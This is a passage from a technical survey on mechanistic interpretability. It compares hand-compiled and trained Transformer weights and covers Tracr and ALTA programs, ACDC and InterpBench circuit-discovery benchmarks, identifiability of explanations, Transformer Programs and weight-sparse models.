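Nobody has proved a minimum parameter count for either hand-written or trained models, so the gap between 10 and 62 parameters can change whenever someone finds a new trick. It is therefore not a reliable measure of how many extra parameters a model needs to learn the solution. Zarechnev compares his 57-parameter model with three hand-coded models of 36 to 40 parameters, a ratio of about 1.4. Compared with the 10-parameter entry, the ratio is 5.7.

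The parameter counts also depend on the counting rules. AdderBoard counts a number once even if the model uses it several times, and leaves out fixed position encodings. Zarechnev's model uses one matrix of ten numbers for three purposes. The 36-parameter model's author gets 95 by counting every non-zero weight, and about 12 by leaving out the embeddings and mixing position schemes. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets stricter rules for a similar contest, where frozen parameters and most stored constants also count.

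Entrants can also choose the number of layers, position encoding, digit order and numerical precision. Two of the hand-coded entries, with 33 and 36 parameters, rely on 64-bit numbers. Differences between the categories therefore can't be attributed to training alone.

Even within one architecture, success can depend on the training data. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, are very rare among random sums. Zarechnev made 80% of the early examples heavy in carries and then gradually reduced the share. A 74-parameter model trained this way learned addition with all three random seeds he tried. With fewer such examples and a less stable schedule, a 75-parameter model had learned it with only about one seed in ten, although the architecture could represent addition in both cases.

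### When training misses a program that fits

Comparing hand-written and trained weights within a single architecture avoids several of these problems. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues set the weights of BERT, a 12-layer Transformer, by hand to solve small logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts such as "Alice is smart" and rules such as "if smart, then evil", then asks whether a statement follows. The first layer puts the text into a standard form. Each later layer applies every rule whose conditions the model has already established, so ten layers can follow ten steps of reasoning. The hand-written model solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

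Zhang and colleagues then trained an ordinary BERT on the same kind of puzzle, using two random generators that could each produce any puzzle in the set, but with different frequencies. A model trained on one generator's puzzles correctly answered 95.5% of new six-step puzzles from that generator and 57.3% of those from the other. After training on both, a small change to one generator still cut accuracy on six-step puzzles from 95.6% to 55.2%.

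The trained model had relied partly on statistical clues, such as the number of rules. More rules make a statement easier to prove, and about 93% of the 80-rule puzzles in the first generator's data had the answer "true". When Zhang and colleagues balanced the data to remove most of this clue, accuracy on the other generator's six-step puzzles rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Many other clues remained, and removing several at once would have required far more data. So BERT could represent the general program, but a less general solution also did well on the training data.

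*ALTA* offers a more systematic way to study such failures. Its compiler, built at Google DeepMind, supports loops. It also represents a feed-forward layer as a list of rules instead of a complete lookup table, which makes much larger programs practical. One program has over 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of variable values but needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

The researchers compiled three programs for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Two pass a running answer along the string, one position per layer. On "1 0 1", the running answers are odd, odd, even. These two programs differ only in whether each position finds its left neighbour by absolute position number or by relative distance. The third uses a head to count the 1s in a single step, then looks up whether the count is even.

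All three compiled models made no errors. To see which programs could be learned, the researchers ran each one on training strings of up to 20 symbols and recorded every variable before and after every layer. They then trained the feed-forward layers to reproduce these execution traces, left the other weights as compiled, and tested the models on strings of 21 to 40 symbols.

| Program that supplied the traces | Result on longer strings |
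| --- | --- |
| Step by step, absolute positions | Failed beyond the training length |
| Step by step, relative positions | Worked at every length tested |
| Count, then look up | Worked unless there were more 1s than in training |

The failures match gaps in the training data. No string of up to 20 symbols can show a model what to do with position 25 or a count of 25. The researchers made this idea precise by deleting every rule, and every condition within a rule, that the training examples didn't require. The trimmed programs generalized the same way as the models trained on traces.

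Models trained only on inputs and answers behaved like the third program. They handled some longer strings but failed on those with more 1s than they had seen in training. The relative step-by-step program would have generalized better, and some of the trained models had enough layers to run it at the training lengths. It also needs only 7 rules after trimming, compared with 31 for the counting program, but counting takes one layer instead of one per position. In this case, training favoured the shallower program over the one with fewer rules. The evidence is the pattern of errors, which another algorithm could also have produced.

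The researchers found something similar with SCAN, a benchmark in which a model turns commands like "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. Their program solves every example, and its trimmed version still solves the hardest test sets. The program may need up to 512 layers, but models trained in the ordinary way generalized poorly even with 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers, so enough depth alone did not lead them to learn a step-by-step solution.

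### Starting from compiled weights

Gradient descent might keep a program that is already in the weights, even if it has trouble finding one. Tracr's compression experiment in section 3 couldn't test this because it froze the compiled weights. *ALTA* partly answers the question with a theorem about training on traces with a penalty on large weights. If the training examples require every part of a program, its compiled feed-forward weights are a local optimum, in the sense that slightly changing any single weight increases the training loss. Otherwise, some weights can change without affecting any training prediction. The theorem doesn't cover the attention layers.

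In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) continued training Tracr models on a new task. One model started with a compiled program for counting the letter "a" and had to learn to count "b". In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could keep counting "a" and add a constant. With a small learning rate, the attention head kept attending to "a" even though the task had changed. With a larger one, its attention changed, but only if the data didn't allow the shortcut. The researchers call a small adjustment on top of the original computation a wrapper, and they found similar wrappers in models that had learned to count through ordinary training.

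Compiled weights seem less stable in experiments on graph neural networks, which pass information along the connections of a graph. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) compiled two standard algorithms into these networks, one that explores a graph outwards from a starting point and one that finds shortest paths. When they trained the networks further on the same tasks, average accuracy fell from 100% to about 81% in one set of runs and 82% in the other. The best runs still reached 98% and 100%, and the results depended heavily on the order of the training examples.

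Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that the layout of the compiled weights is part of the problem. Each variable is stored in a single number, so a small disturbance can do a lot of damage. The loss changed more gradually around the solutions that training had found. These networks restrict attention to connected points, so the result may not carry over to Transformers. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the runs that stayed near 100% kept the compiled program.

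Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks, which learned the same algorithms from scratch, cast doubt on that last point. The best graph-exploration network reached 99.7% accuracy, yet such networks predicted the algorithm's intermediate steps well only at the beginning, even though their training had included those steps. *ALTA*'s traces had worked better for one parity program, probably because they specified the input and output of every feed-forward layer and the attention was already correct. Saldyt and Kambhampati's training only required the intermediate steps as extra outputs, so the networks could still compute the final answer in some other way.

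## Compiled models as tests of circuit-discovery methods

Before researchers can say whether a trained model resembles a compiled one, they have to find out what the trained model does, and their methods for doing this can fail. They can check these methods on compiled models, because they can look up the right answer in the program.

### How ACDC searches for a circuit

Researchers traced the induction circuit described in section 4 largely by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates the most repetitive part of such work. The user still chooses a behaviour, inputs that show it, a measure of performance and how finely to divide the model.

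ACDC treats the model as a computation graph whose nodes are the embeddings, heads, feed-forward layers and output. The graph has an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output from the residual stream. An edge into a head leads to its queries, keys or values. Even a two-layer attention-only model with 16 heads has 305 edges.

The user pairs each input with a "corrupted" input that doesn't call for the same behaviour. ACDC runs the model on the corrupted input, stores every activation, and then works backwards from the output:

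1. It picks an edge into the current node and replaces what the edge carries with the value stored from the corrupted input.
2. It measures how far the output now is from the full model's output.
3. If the replacement has increased this distance by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge for good. Otherwise it restores the edge.
4. After testing every edge into the node, it moves to the next node back.

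In symbols, if *G* is the full model and *H* is what remains of it, ACDC removes edge *e* when

D(*G*, *H* without *e*) − D(*G*, *H*) < τ

For language models, D is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit. The order of testing can also change the circuit, because ACDC tests each edge with the previously removed edges still missing.

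Replacing an activation with its value on another input, as Redwood did in section 4, is called an interchange intervention. Such a swap can only expose an edge whose value differs between the two inputs. In section 3's `frac_prevs` model, for example, one edge carries `is_x` from the feed-forward layer to the attention head. On the input "xacx", swapping this edge gives:

| Corrupted input | `is_x` taken from it | Output | The edge seems |
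| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| caxx | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2 | Necessary |
| xbcx | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | Irrelevant |

Averaging over many pairs of inputs solves this problem for `is_x`, but not for components that depend only on position, because all inputs have the same positions. Conmy and colleagues had to randomize the position embeddings in the corrupted runs before ACDC could find such components.

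### A perfect score on compiled models

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the circuits of `frac_prevs` (10 edges) and a Tracr program that reverses a list (15 edges), and on three circuits that researchers had found by hand in language models. They scored ACDC by its AUROC, which is normally the chance that a method ranks a random circuit edge above a random edge from outside the circuit. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They filled the gaps between thresholds pessimistically, so a score below 0.5 here doesn't necessarily mean that ACDC did worse than guessing.

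| Model and task | Swapped values | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracr, `frac_prevs` | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Tracr, reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2, naming who receives an object | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| GPT-2, completing a range of years | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Four-layer model, completing Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |

ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly with zeros, but zeros did worse than swapped values on all three language-model tasks. Someone who chose between the two settings using the Tracr models would have picked the wrong one for trained models, if the hand-found circuits are right. Conmy and colleagues warn that those circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

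Setting edges to zero probably works so well on compiled models because an idle component already writes exactly zero, and a component reads nothing from the dimensions of variables it doesn't need. Zeroing an unnecessary edge therefore changes nothing.

ACDC also worked on a trained induction model of the design Redwood had studied. At one threshold, it found the previous-token head and both induction heads that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had identified. As a control, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC and two competing methods on a model with scrambled weights. All three methods matched the trained model's behaviour much better than the scrambled model's, but the two competitors also made some progress on the scrambled model, which suggests that they are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

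### Training a model to keep a compiled circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *INTERPBENCH* that compiled models are too unlike trained ones to be a fair test. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, none of its variables are in superposition, and its task uses only a small part of the network. Compressing the residual stream, as Lindner and colleagues did, still leaves components that do nothing.

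Gupta and colleagues instead trained new Transformers to imitate the compiled ones from the inside. They gave each new model the same number of layers as the compiled model but up to four heads per layer, where the compiled model usually had one or two. They assigned each compiled head to a random head in the same layer and each feed-forward layer to its counterpart. The remaining heads had no assigned role. Training then combined three losses, each computed on a base input and sometimes a second input:

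| Loss | What training replaces | Desired output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interchange | A compiled component's output and its counterpart's, each with its value on the second input | The same from both models |
| Strictness | The output of a component with no assigned role, with its value on the second input | The correct answer for the base input |
| Behaviour | Nothing | The correct answer for the base input |

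The first and last losses make up interchange intervention training, an existing method. Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss and called the result strict interchange intervention training.

Suppose a program computes 3*x* + 2, and only one of the model's three components has an assigned role. That component could compute 3*x* + 2 while the other two add *x* and −*x*. For *x* = 1, the model outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. The extra components also cancel out whenever training swaps only the assigned component, so the interchange loss doesn't detect them. The strictness loss detects them because replacing the second component's output with its value for *x* = 4 changes the model's output to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

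In the 16 main models, swapping the output of a single unassigned component almost never changed the answer. The largest effect was in the `frac_prevs` model, where a swap changed 9% of outputs. In models trained without the strictness loss, unassigned components often affected the answer.

The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 85 models based on Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, a collection generated with language models. Gupta and colleagues also trained one model on a circuit for indirect-object identification, the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". They used a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 and assigned each step to a whole layer.

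These models are hybrids under section 1's five senses. The compiler determines how the work is divided among components. The losses measure only the effects of swapping whole components, so they leave the encoding to gradient descent. Gupta and colleagues suggest studying how such models represent their variables, but each current model performs a single task and has too few variables to show superposition.

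### How realistic and how correct the models are

To measure realism, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary models on the same tasks. For `frac_prevs`, they compared histograms of the weights in one feed-forward matrix. The KL divergence was 6.87 between the ordinary and compiled models, and 0.16 between the ordinary and InterpBench-style models. But a histogram doesn't record where each weight is in the matrix, so a shuffled copy of a trained matrix would match the original perfectly.

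Their other test is more informative. They ran ACDC at many thresholds, replaced everything it rejected with average values, and recorded how accuracy changed. Over five tasks, the results for ordinary models correlated at 0.80 with the results for InterpBench-style models and at 0.57 with the results for compiled models. ACDC also generally found the circuit more easily in compiled models than in InterpBench models.

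However, the "known" circuits may not be entirely correct. The strictness loss lets an unassigned component add a constant, which the rest of the model may depend on. This would explain why setting just one unassigned component to zero sometimes changed many answers. In the model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing one such component changed every output by at least 0.05.

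Components with constant outputs can't explain the results of replacing components with their averages, because replacing a constant with its average changes nothing. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the unassigned components of the `frac_prevs` model with their averages at once, none of its answers stayed within 0.05 of the correct value. The outputs of these components must therefore vary, and either their effects cancel or many small errors add up. The other models did better. Two of the 16 kept perfect accuracy, and most of those with categorical outputs stayed above 80%. When they later trained 69 of the models, Gupta and colleagues swapped random groups of unassigned components together, which discourages such components from compensating for each other.

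### What the methods score

Several other methods use gradients instead of testing edges one at a time. Edge attribution patching uses them to estimate the effect of every edge at once. A variant uses integrated gradients, averaging the gradients at several points between the original and corrupted runs. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask that determines which components or edges to keep, and Edge Pruning (2024) learns a similar mask over edges.

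Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC did significantly better than every other method they tested except attribution patching with integrated gradients, though its advantage over the edge version of Subnetwork Probing was very small. The benchmark itself may have contributed to ACDC's lead. The gradients were tiny and carried little information for the other methods, possibly because the researchers had trained each model until it passed every test.

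Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran these methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. They also limited each method to at most the number of edges in the true circuit and measured its precision (the share of selected edges that belong to the circuit) and recall (the share of the circuit that the method finds). All figures are medians.

| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
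| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Attribution patching | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

ACDC found only a little over half of a typical circuit, even though its AUROC is nearly perfect. This can happen because the circuits are sparse, with a median of 5.7% of the model's edges. A circuit of that size has about 15 edges in a graph of 262. An AUROC of 0.98 means that, on average, about five of the other 247 edges rank above a given circuit edge, which is enough to push several circuit edges out of the top 15.

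The ranking also depends on how researchers calculate the AUROC. When Tan and colleagues used ten fixed circuit sizes instead of all thresholds, attribution patching with integrated gradients ranked first, and ACDC ranked below two of the team's own methods. One of these methods trains a neural network on models with known circuits and uses it to predict the circuits of new models, so InterpBench can supply training data as well as tests.

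InterpBench is also less varied than its size suggests. Many of its programs perform simple operations, such as adding 1 to each number or taking a square root, that require no communication between positions. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of the 84 models based on RASP programs because the circuits in those models duplicated those of eight others.

### Why 21 of 30 programs failed

To add variety, Tan and colleagues took 30 programs from TracrBench, compiled them and applied the same strict training. They checked whether each trained model gave the same answers as its program on new inputs. Eight models passed, 21 failed, and one program took too long to compile for the check.

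This training provides far more help than ordinary training because it specifies the role of each assigned component and rewards the model for performing it. Yet most of these models didn't produce the right outputs, let alone implement the right circuit. This fits the finding in section 7 that training can fail to find a program the architecture can run.

The 21 failures out of 30 don't give a failure rate for compiled programs in general, because Gupta and colleagues had already trained models successfully on 59 other TracrBench programs, and the remaining ones may have been unusually hard. A failure also doesn't show that the weights can't implement the program, since longer training, different settings or a wider model might have worked. The new models may also have struggled with the required layout rather than the task. A model trained only on correct answers could solve the same task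 with a different algorithm or division of work.

Similarly, the eight successes show only that gradient descent can produce a compiled program's circuit when the loss requires it, not that it would do so otherwise.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit-discovery method can also be counted as failing when it finds a different circuit that works equally well. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the edge version of Subnetwork Probing preserved the models' behaviour much better than plain attribution patching, although it recovered less of the known circuit. The average gap between the circuits' performance and the full model's was 0.047 for Subnetwork Probing, 0.168 for attribution patching and 0.043 for ACDC.

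Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense, using the tiny XOR networks from section 1. They separated two ways of working:

| Starting point | What the researcher does next | What they found in one XOR network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A circuit that reproduces the behaviour | Interprets its parts | 85 perfect circuits, each with hundreds of interpretations |
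| A candidate algorithm | Looks for its variables in the network with interchange interventions | 159 perfect locations for two candidate algorithms |

Starting from an algorithm therefore doesn't avoid the problem. XOR can be written as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the paper lists 56 such formulas that a network of the right depth could compute. Both candidates that Méloux and colleagues tested passed perfectly, each in more than one place in the network. In their wider experiments, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid location for an algorithm's variables, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

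They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and examined its last few layers, which were small enough to search. These contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't determine which explanation is right, since several can be equally small, and having one fewer component is a weak reason to prefer a completely different algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues point out that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But comparing trained models with compiled programs requires one, or at least a limit on how much the explanations can differ. Otherwise the same network could match two programs that differ at every intermediate step. InterpBench narrows the range of possible explanations by penalizing any influence from unassigned components, but ordinary training has no such penalty.

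### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Sun and Toneva respond to this ambiguity by asking only whether two models share an algorithm, without trying to say what it is. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their measure, congruity, approximates this by comparing each model with variants of itself:

1. Make a variant of model A that keeps A's algorithm, by changing components that don't affect its behaviour.
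2. Measure how well a linear map carries A's activations onto the variant's, and how well one carries them onto model B's. Score 1 if the variant is at least as close as B, and 0 otherwise.
3. Do the same starting from B, and repeat the whole procedure *n* times with new variants.

If *s* is the total score, then

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

When A and B share an algorithm, B should be as close to A as A's own variants are. Each comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so *s* is about *n* and congruity is about 1. If the variant is always closer to A than B is, *s* is 2*n* and congruity is 0.

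Sun and Toneva tested this measure on the permutation detectors in section 1, making the variants with Gupta and colleagues' technique. The scores in that section, 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, are average congruities. With 100 rounds, or 200 comparisons, a score of 0.43 could mean that the variant was closer 157 times, and a score of 0.01 that it was closer 199 times.

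The average of 0.43 seems to include comparisons between implementations of the same program, which score much higher. If those scored about 1, different sorting programs would average only about 0.24 with each other. That is still well above 0.01, but it shows that congruity is also affected by differences between programs that a person would describe in the same way.

Applying congruity to an ordinarily trained model still requires circuit discovery, because a researcher has to know which components are irrelevant before making variants of the model. The methods for finding these components recovered about half of a typical circuit in Tan and colleagues' tests. Congruity also relies on linear maps, so a different encoding can look like a different algorithm. The compressed sorting model in section 3 illustrates this risk.

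The permutation-detector experiment shows that congruity can distinguish known algorithms, but not whether a model trained only on examples would detect permutations by sorting, counting or some other method. The paper also uses congruity to compare GPT-2 with Pythia, another family of language models (see section 11).

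## Transformers trained in a form that can be printed as a program

Researchers can avoid much of the guesswork in section 8 by restricting a model before training so that whatever it learns is already a program. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) constrained the weights to a layout much like Tracr's and used gradient descent to find the program. They call the resulting models Transformer Programs, and each one can be automatically converted into Python code that computes the same function.

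### Named variables and discrete choices

The residual stream of a Transformer Program is a list of named variables, each a one-hot vector with *k* dimensions. The stream starts with the token and the position. Each head then adds one new variable in dimensions that no other variable uses, which rules out superposition.

For each head, training chooses which variables supply the queries, keys and values. It also chooses a *k* by *k* table of 0s and 1s that defines which key value each query value matches. Every row has exactly one 1, so a rule like "attend to all smaller numbers", which the sorting program in section 3 uses, is hard to express. The head attends to the nearest matching position, or to the first token if nothing matches.

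Other heads count matches by adding 1 for each match. Each feed-forward layer reads two variables and works as a lookup table. A final classifier adds up scores for each possible answer, and its weights remain ordinary real numbers.

Gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice, so during training the model uses a weighted mixture of the options. Option *i* has a trainable score z_i and gets the weight

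p_i = exp((z_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((z_j + g_j) / τ)

Here g_i is random noise, which makes the model try different options, and τ is called the temperature. Without noise, two options with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 0.58 and 0.42 when τ is 3, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 when τ is 0.1. Friedman and colleagues lowered τ from 3 to 0.01 during training, then kept the top-scoring option for every choice and printed the result.

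### A learned induction program

Their first task was a form of induction. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the model has to output the number that followed that letter earlier, so "a1b2b2a" gives 1. The model had two layers with one head each. The best of five runs got every held-out example right, and its program, shortened and with some names changed, looks like this:

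```
def rule_1(q_pos, k_pos):
    if q_pos in {1, 9}: return k_pos == 0
    if q_pos in {2}:    return k_pos == 1
    if q_pos in {3}:    return k_pos == 2
    ...
prev = aggregate(select_closest(positions, positions, rule_1), tokens)

def rule_2(token, prev):
    if token in {"a"}:  return prev == "a"
    if token in {"b"}:  return prev == "b"
    ...
out = aggregate(select_closest(prev, tokens, rule_2), tokens)
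```

This is the two-step program from section 2. The model learned which variables to read and what to match, but its architecture supplied one-hot variables, two heads in successive layers and attention to a single position. Those features make up nearly the whole design of the compiled induction model in section 3.

The code also differs from what a programmer would write. Instead of using `indices - 1`, it lists every position separately, and it wrongly points position 9 to position 0 instead of 8. The error is harmless because position 9 is always last, so no other position reads what the first head stores there.

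### Accuracy by task

Friedman and colleagues also trained Transformer Programs on the tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to introduce RASP, and reported the share of individual output tokens that were correct. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 such models and also measured how often the whole output was correct. The table gives the best models' results in percent.

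| Task | Tokens, Friedman and colleagues | Tokens, Lee and colleagues | Whole outputs, Lee and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count each token's occurrences | 100.0 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Count the tokens that are equally common | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
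| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Add two numbers | – | 75.12 | 2.73 |

These tasks are very small. The bracket strings had at most 16 tokens, the other sequences had about eight, and the numbers to add had one or two digits. Lee and colleagues later raised whole-answer accuracy on addition to 76.30% by using a better mix of training examples, more heads and a different training length.

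Ordinary Transformers did better on most of the tasks, except the two that involve counting, for which Transformer Programs have built-in heads. When Friedman and colleagues increased the vocabulary and the maximum length to 16, both kinds of model got worse, but the gap between them in the hardest setting was more than 50 percentage points. Transformer Programs compared better with ordinary Transformers on some small language tasks. A Transformer Program had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1 at finding names of people, places and organizations in news sentences, against 70.5 for an ordinary Transformer.

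Friedman and colleagues attribute most of the failures to training, because they could write correct programs by hand for many of the tasks. They tested this on reversing sequences of up to 16 tokens. Starting from random values, a two-layer model reached only about 24% accuracy. When they set both attention heads and the variables that the feed-forward layer reads by hand, then trained the rest, accuracy reached 99.9% in two of three runs. When training also had to choose what the first head reads, accuracy was 44% or less. As with the logic puzzles in section 7, gradient descent didn't find the right program even though the architecture could represent it.

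*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) tried to fix this with more flexible attention and a different way of turning mixtures into choices. Accuracy on the equally-common-tokens task rose from 66.78% to 91.81%, but Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% for the original method, so the baseline seems unstable. When Lee and colleagues implemented the same changes for frequency ranking, average accuracy fell from 81.78% to 64.98%.

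### What gets lost when mixtures become choices

The temperature schedule forces a model to use one option per choice instead of a mixture, and this can ruin a good solution. At one point in training, one of Lee and colleagues' addition models got 90.50% of whole answers right while still using mixtures. The program extracted at that point got all the answer digits right only 14.16% of the time. Training continued as the temperature fell, and the model finished at 56.12%.

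On the equally-common-tokens task, all five runs also exceeded 99.89% with mixtures, but only one ended with a program that scored 100%. So even in an architecture designed for programs, gradient descent often first solved the task in a form that wasn't a program. This is a good reason not to assume that ordinary training, which never forces the model to commit to discrete choices, would produce a program.

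### Readable code that no one would write

Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program with about 300 lines and over 99% accuracy. The RASP program sorts by counting smaller tokens, but this one combines clues from different heads. One head checks for a 1 when filling an early position and for a 4 when filling a later one. If it finds a 1, the classifier raises the score for 1 in the first two positions. Other heads contribute similar clues, though a few work in pairs across layers. The best sorting model had three layers of eight heads each, while the RASP solution needs two layers of one head each.

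Reading the code helped Lee and colleagues find a bug. Their counting program had a perfect test score, but when given seven 4s it output 6 at every position. They could see from the code that the program had counted to seven correctly. It couldn't output 7 because no training example had that answer, so the classifier had no label for it. After they added examples with larger counts and retrained, all five models were correct on every one of the 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values.

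Frequency ranking was much harder to follow. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. The scores for the second place were:

| Contribution | Score for 3 | Score for 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A head that counts the 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The head counted the 4s correctly. The mistake came from how the classifier weighed that count against dozens of other inputs, and printing those weights doesn't explain them. The program has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components, and Lee and colleagues did not recover its full algorithm. It is a program in that a computer can run it and a person can trace any one answer, but it has no short description like "count, then sort by count".

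### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) get much shorter programs by restricting the model more. Every variable in their Discrete Transformer is a single number. An attention head copies one number from one position, and a small feed-forward module computes one number from two others. The output is a weighted sum of all the variables. As in Transformer Programs, training starts with mixtures and gradually turns them into discrete choices, here by lowering the temperature from 10 to 0.1.

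This time, the conversion to code is approximate. Zhang and colleagues test whether each head attends a fixed number of places back or attends to the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each feed-forward module, they record the inputs and outputs and run PySR, which searches for a matching formula by repeatedly mutating and combining candidates. They then start from the output and substitute these pieces backwards until only the input is left.

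One task is to compute the XOR of the last two bits. If *x* is the current bit and *y* the previous one, the search found this formula for the feed-forward module:

v = 3.57 (y − 0.41)(x − 0.41) − 0.61

Two heads had both learned to fetch *y*. Combining their weights, the output is

−0.56 v + 0.17 x + 0.17 y

Multiplying this out gives almost exactly x + y − 2xy, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal. A programmer would write `x != y`. The learned version is correct and short, but it takes some algebra to see what it computes.

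Zhang and colleagues tested the extracted programs on 29 tasks:

| Type of task | Number | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear arithmetic, such as running sums | 8 | All correct on six, 67% on dividing binary numbers by 3, 2% on simulating magnetic motion |
| Non-linear rules, such as parity and maximum | 16 | All correct on 14, 99% on binary addition, 98% on balanced brackets |
| Continuous quantities, such as moving averages | 5 | Typical errors below 0.01 |

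The tasks were chosen to have rules that a fixed-size formula can express, so the high success rate is little evidence of success on other tasks. Every input also had a length of ten, and the extracted code can depend on that length. In the running-sum task, the model writes its totals after the ten inputs, so the next number to add is always nine places back. The extracted program hard-codes this offset of nine and would pick the wrong number in a list of any other length.

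The two hypotheses about attention are also restrictive because neither covers a head that matches tokens, as an induction head does. For a task that required looking up a value by its key, Zhang and colleagues had to add matching to the hypotheses by hand.

Their clearest evidence that the architecture shapes the program comes from the task of finding the larger of two neighbouring numbers. The model normally computed y + ReLU(x − y). When they removed the feed-forward modules, it instead learned a head that attends to the larger number and copies it. Both programs are correct and were learned from the same data, so finding one of them in a trained model doesn't show that the task naturally leads to that algorithm.

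### Weight-sparse Transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) imposed a looser constraint, which allows very few connections but doesn't restrict which variables and operations the model learns. They trained language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They started with all the weights and tightened the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also zeroed about three-quarters of the activations at many points in the network.

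To measure the effect, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well, with everything outside it fixed at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. They then studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple:

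| Task | What the circuit does |
| --- | --- |
| Close a string with the right kind of quote mark | One neuron detects quote marks and another records which kind, then a head attends to the opening quote and copies the kind |
| Close a list with one bracket or two | A head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | A head copies the variable's name to the place where its type appears, then a second head finds that name and copies the type |

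The first circuit has only nine connections and would be easy to write in RASP. The third has the same structure as the induction program, but training produced it without named variables or all-or-nothing attention. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones can be explained individually, which isn't true in dense models.

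Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained. The circuits also don't fully pass the stricter swapping test from section 4.

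The 16-fold difference suggests that ordinary training doesn't produce such compact circuits. Dense models may still use some of the same methods. Because the bracket circuit takes an average, Gao and colleagues expected a long list to dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, and dense models of similar ability made it too. This is consistent with the dense models also taking an average, though other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

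Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quote and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The dense model therefore represents the kind of quote in a way that can be changed through the map. But training pushed the sparse model to match the dense one's activations, so the test can't show that the dense model would have an equally small circuit of its own.

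## Recovering programs from ordinarily trained Transformers

The models in section 9 are readable because researchers restricted them before training. An ordinary Transformer has no such restrictions, and nobody knows in advance whether its weights contain a short program. The first researchers to attempt decompilation therefore worked on Tracr's output, where they could check every answer.

### Learning to reverse the compiler

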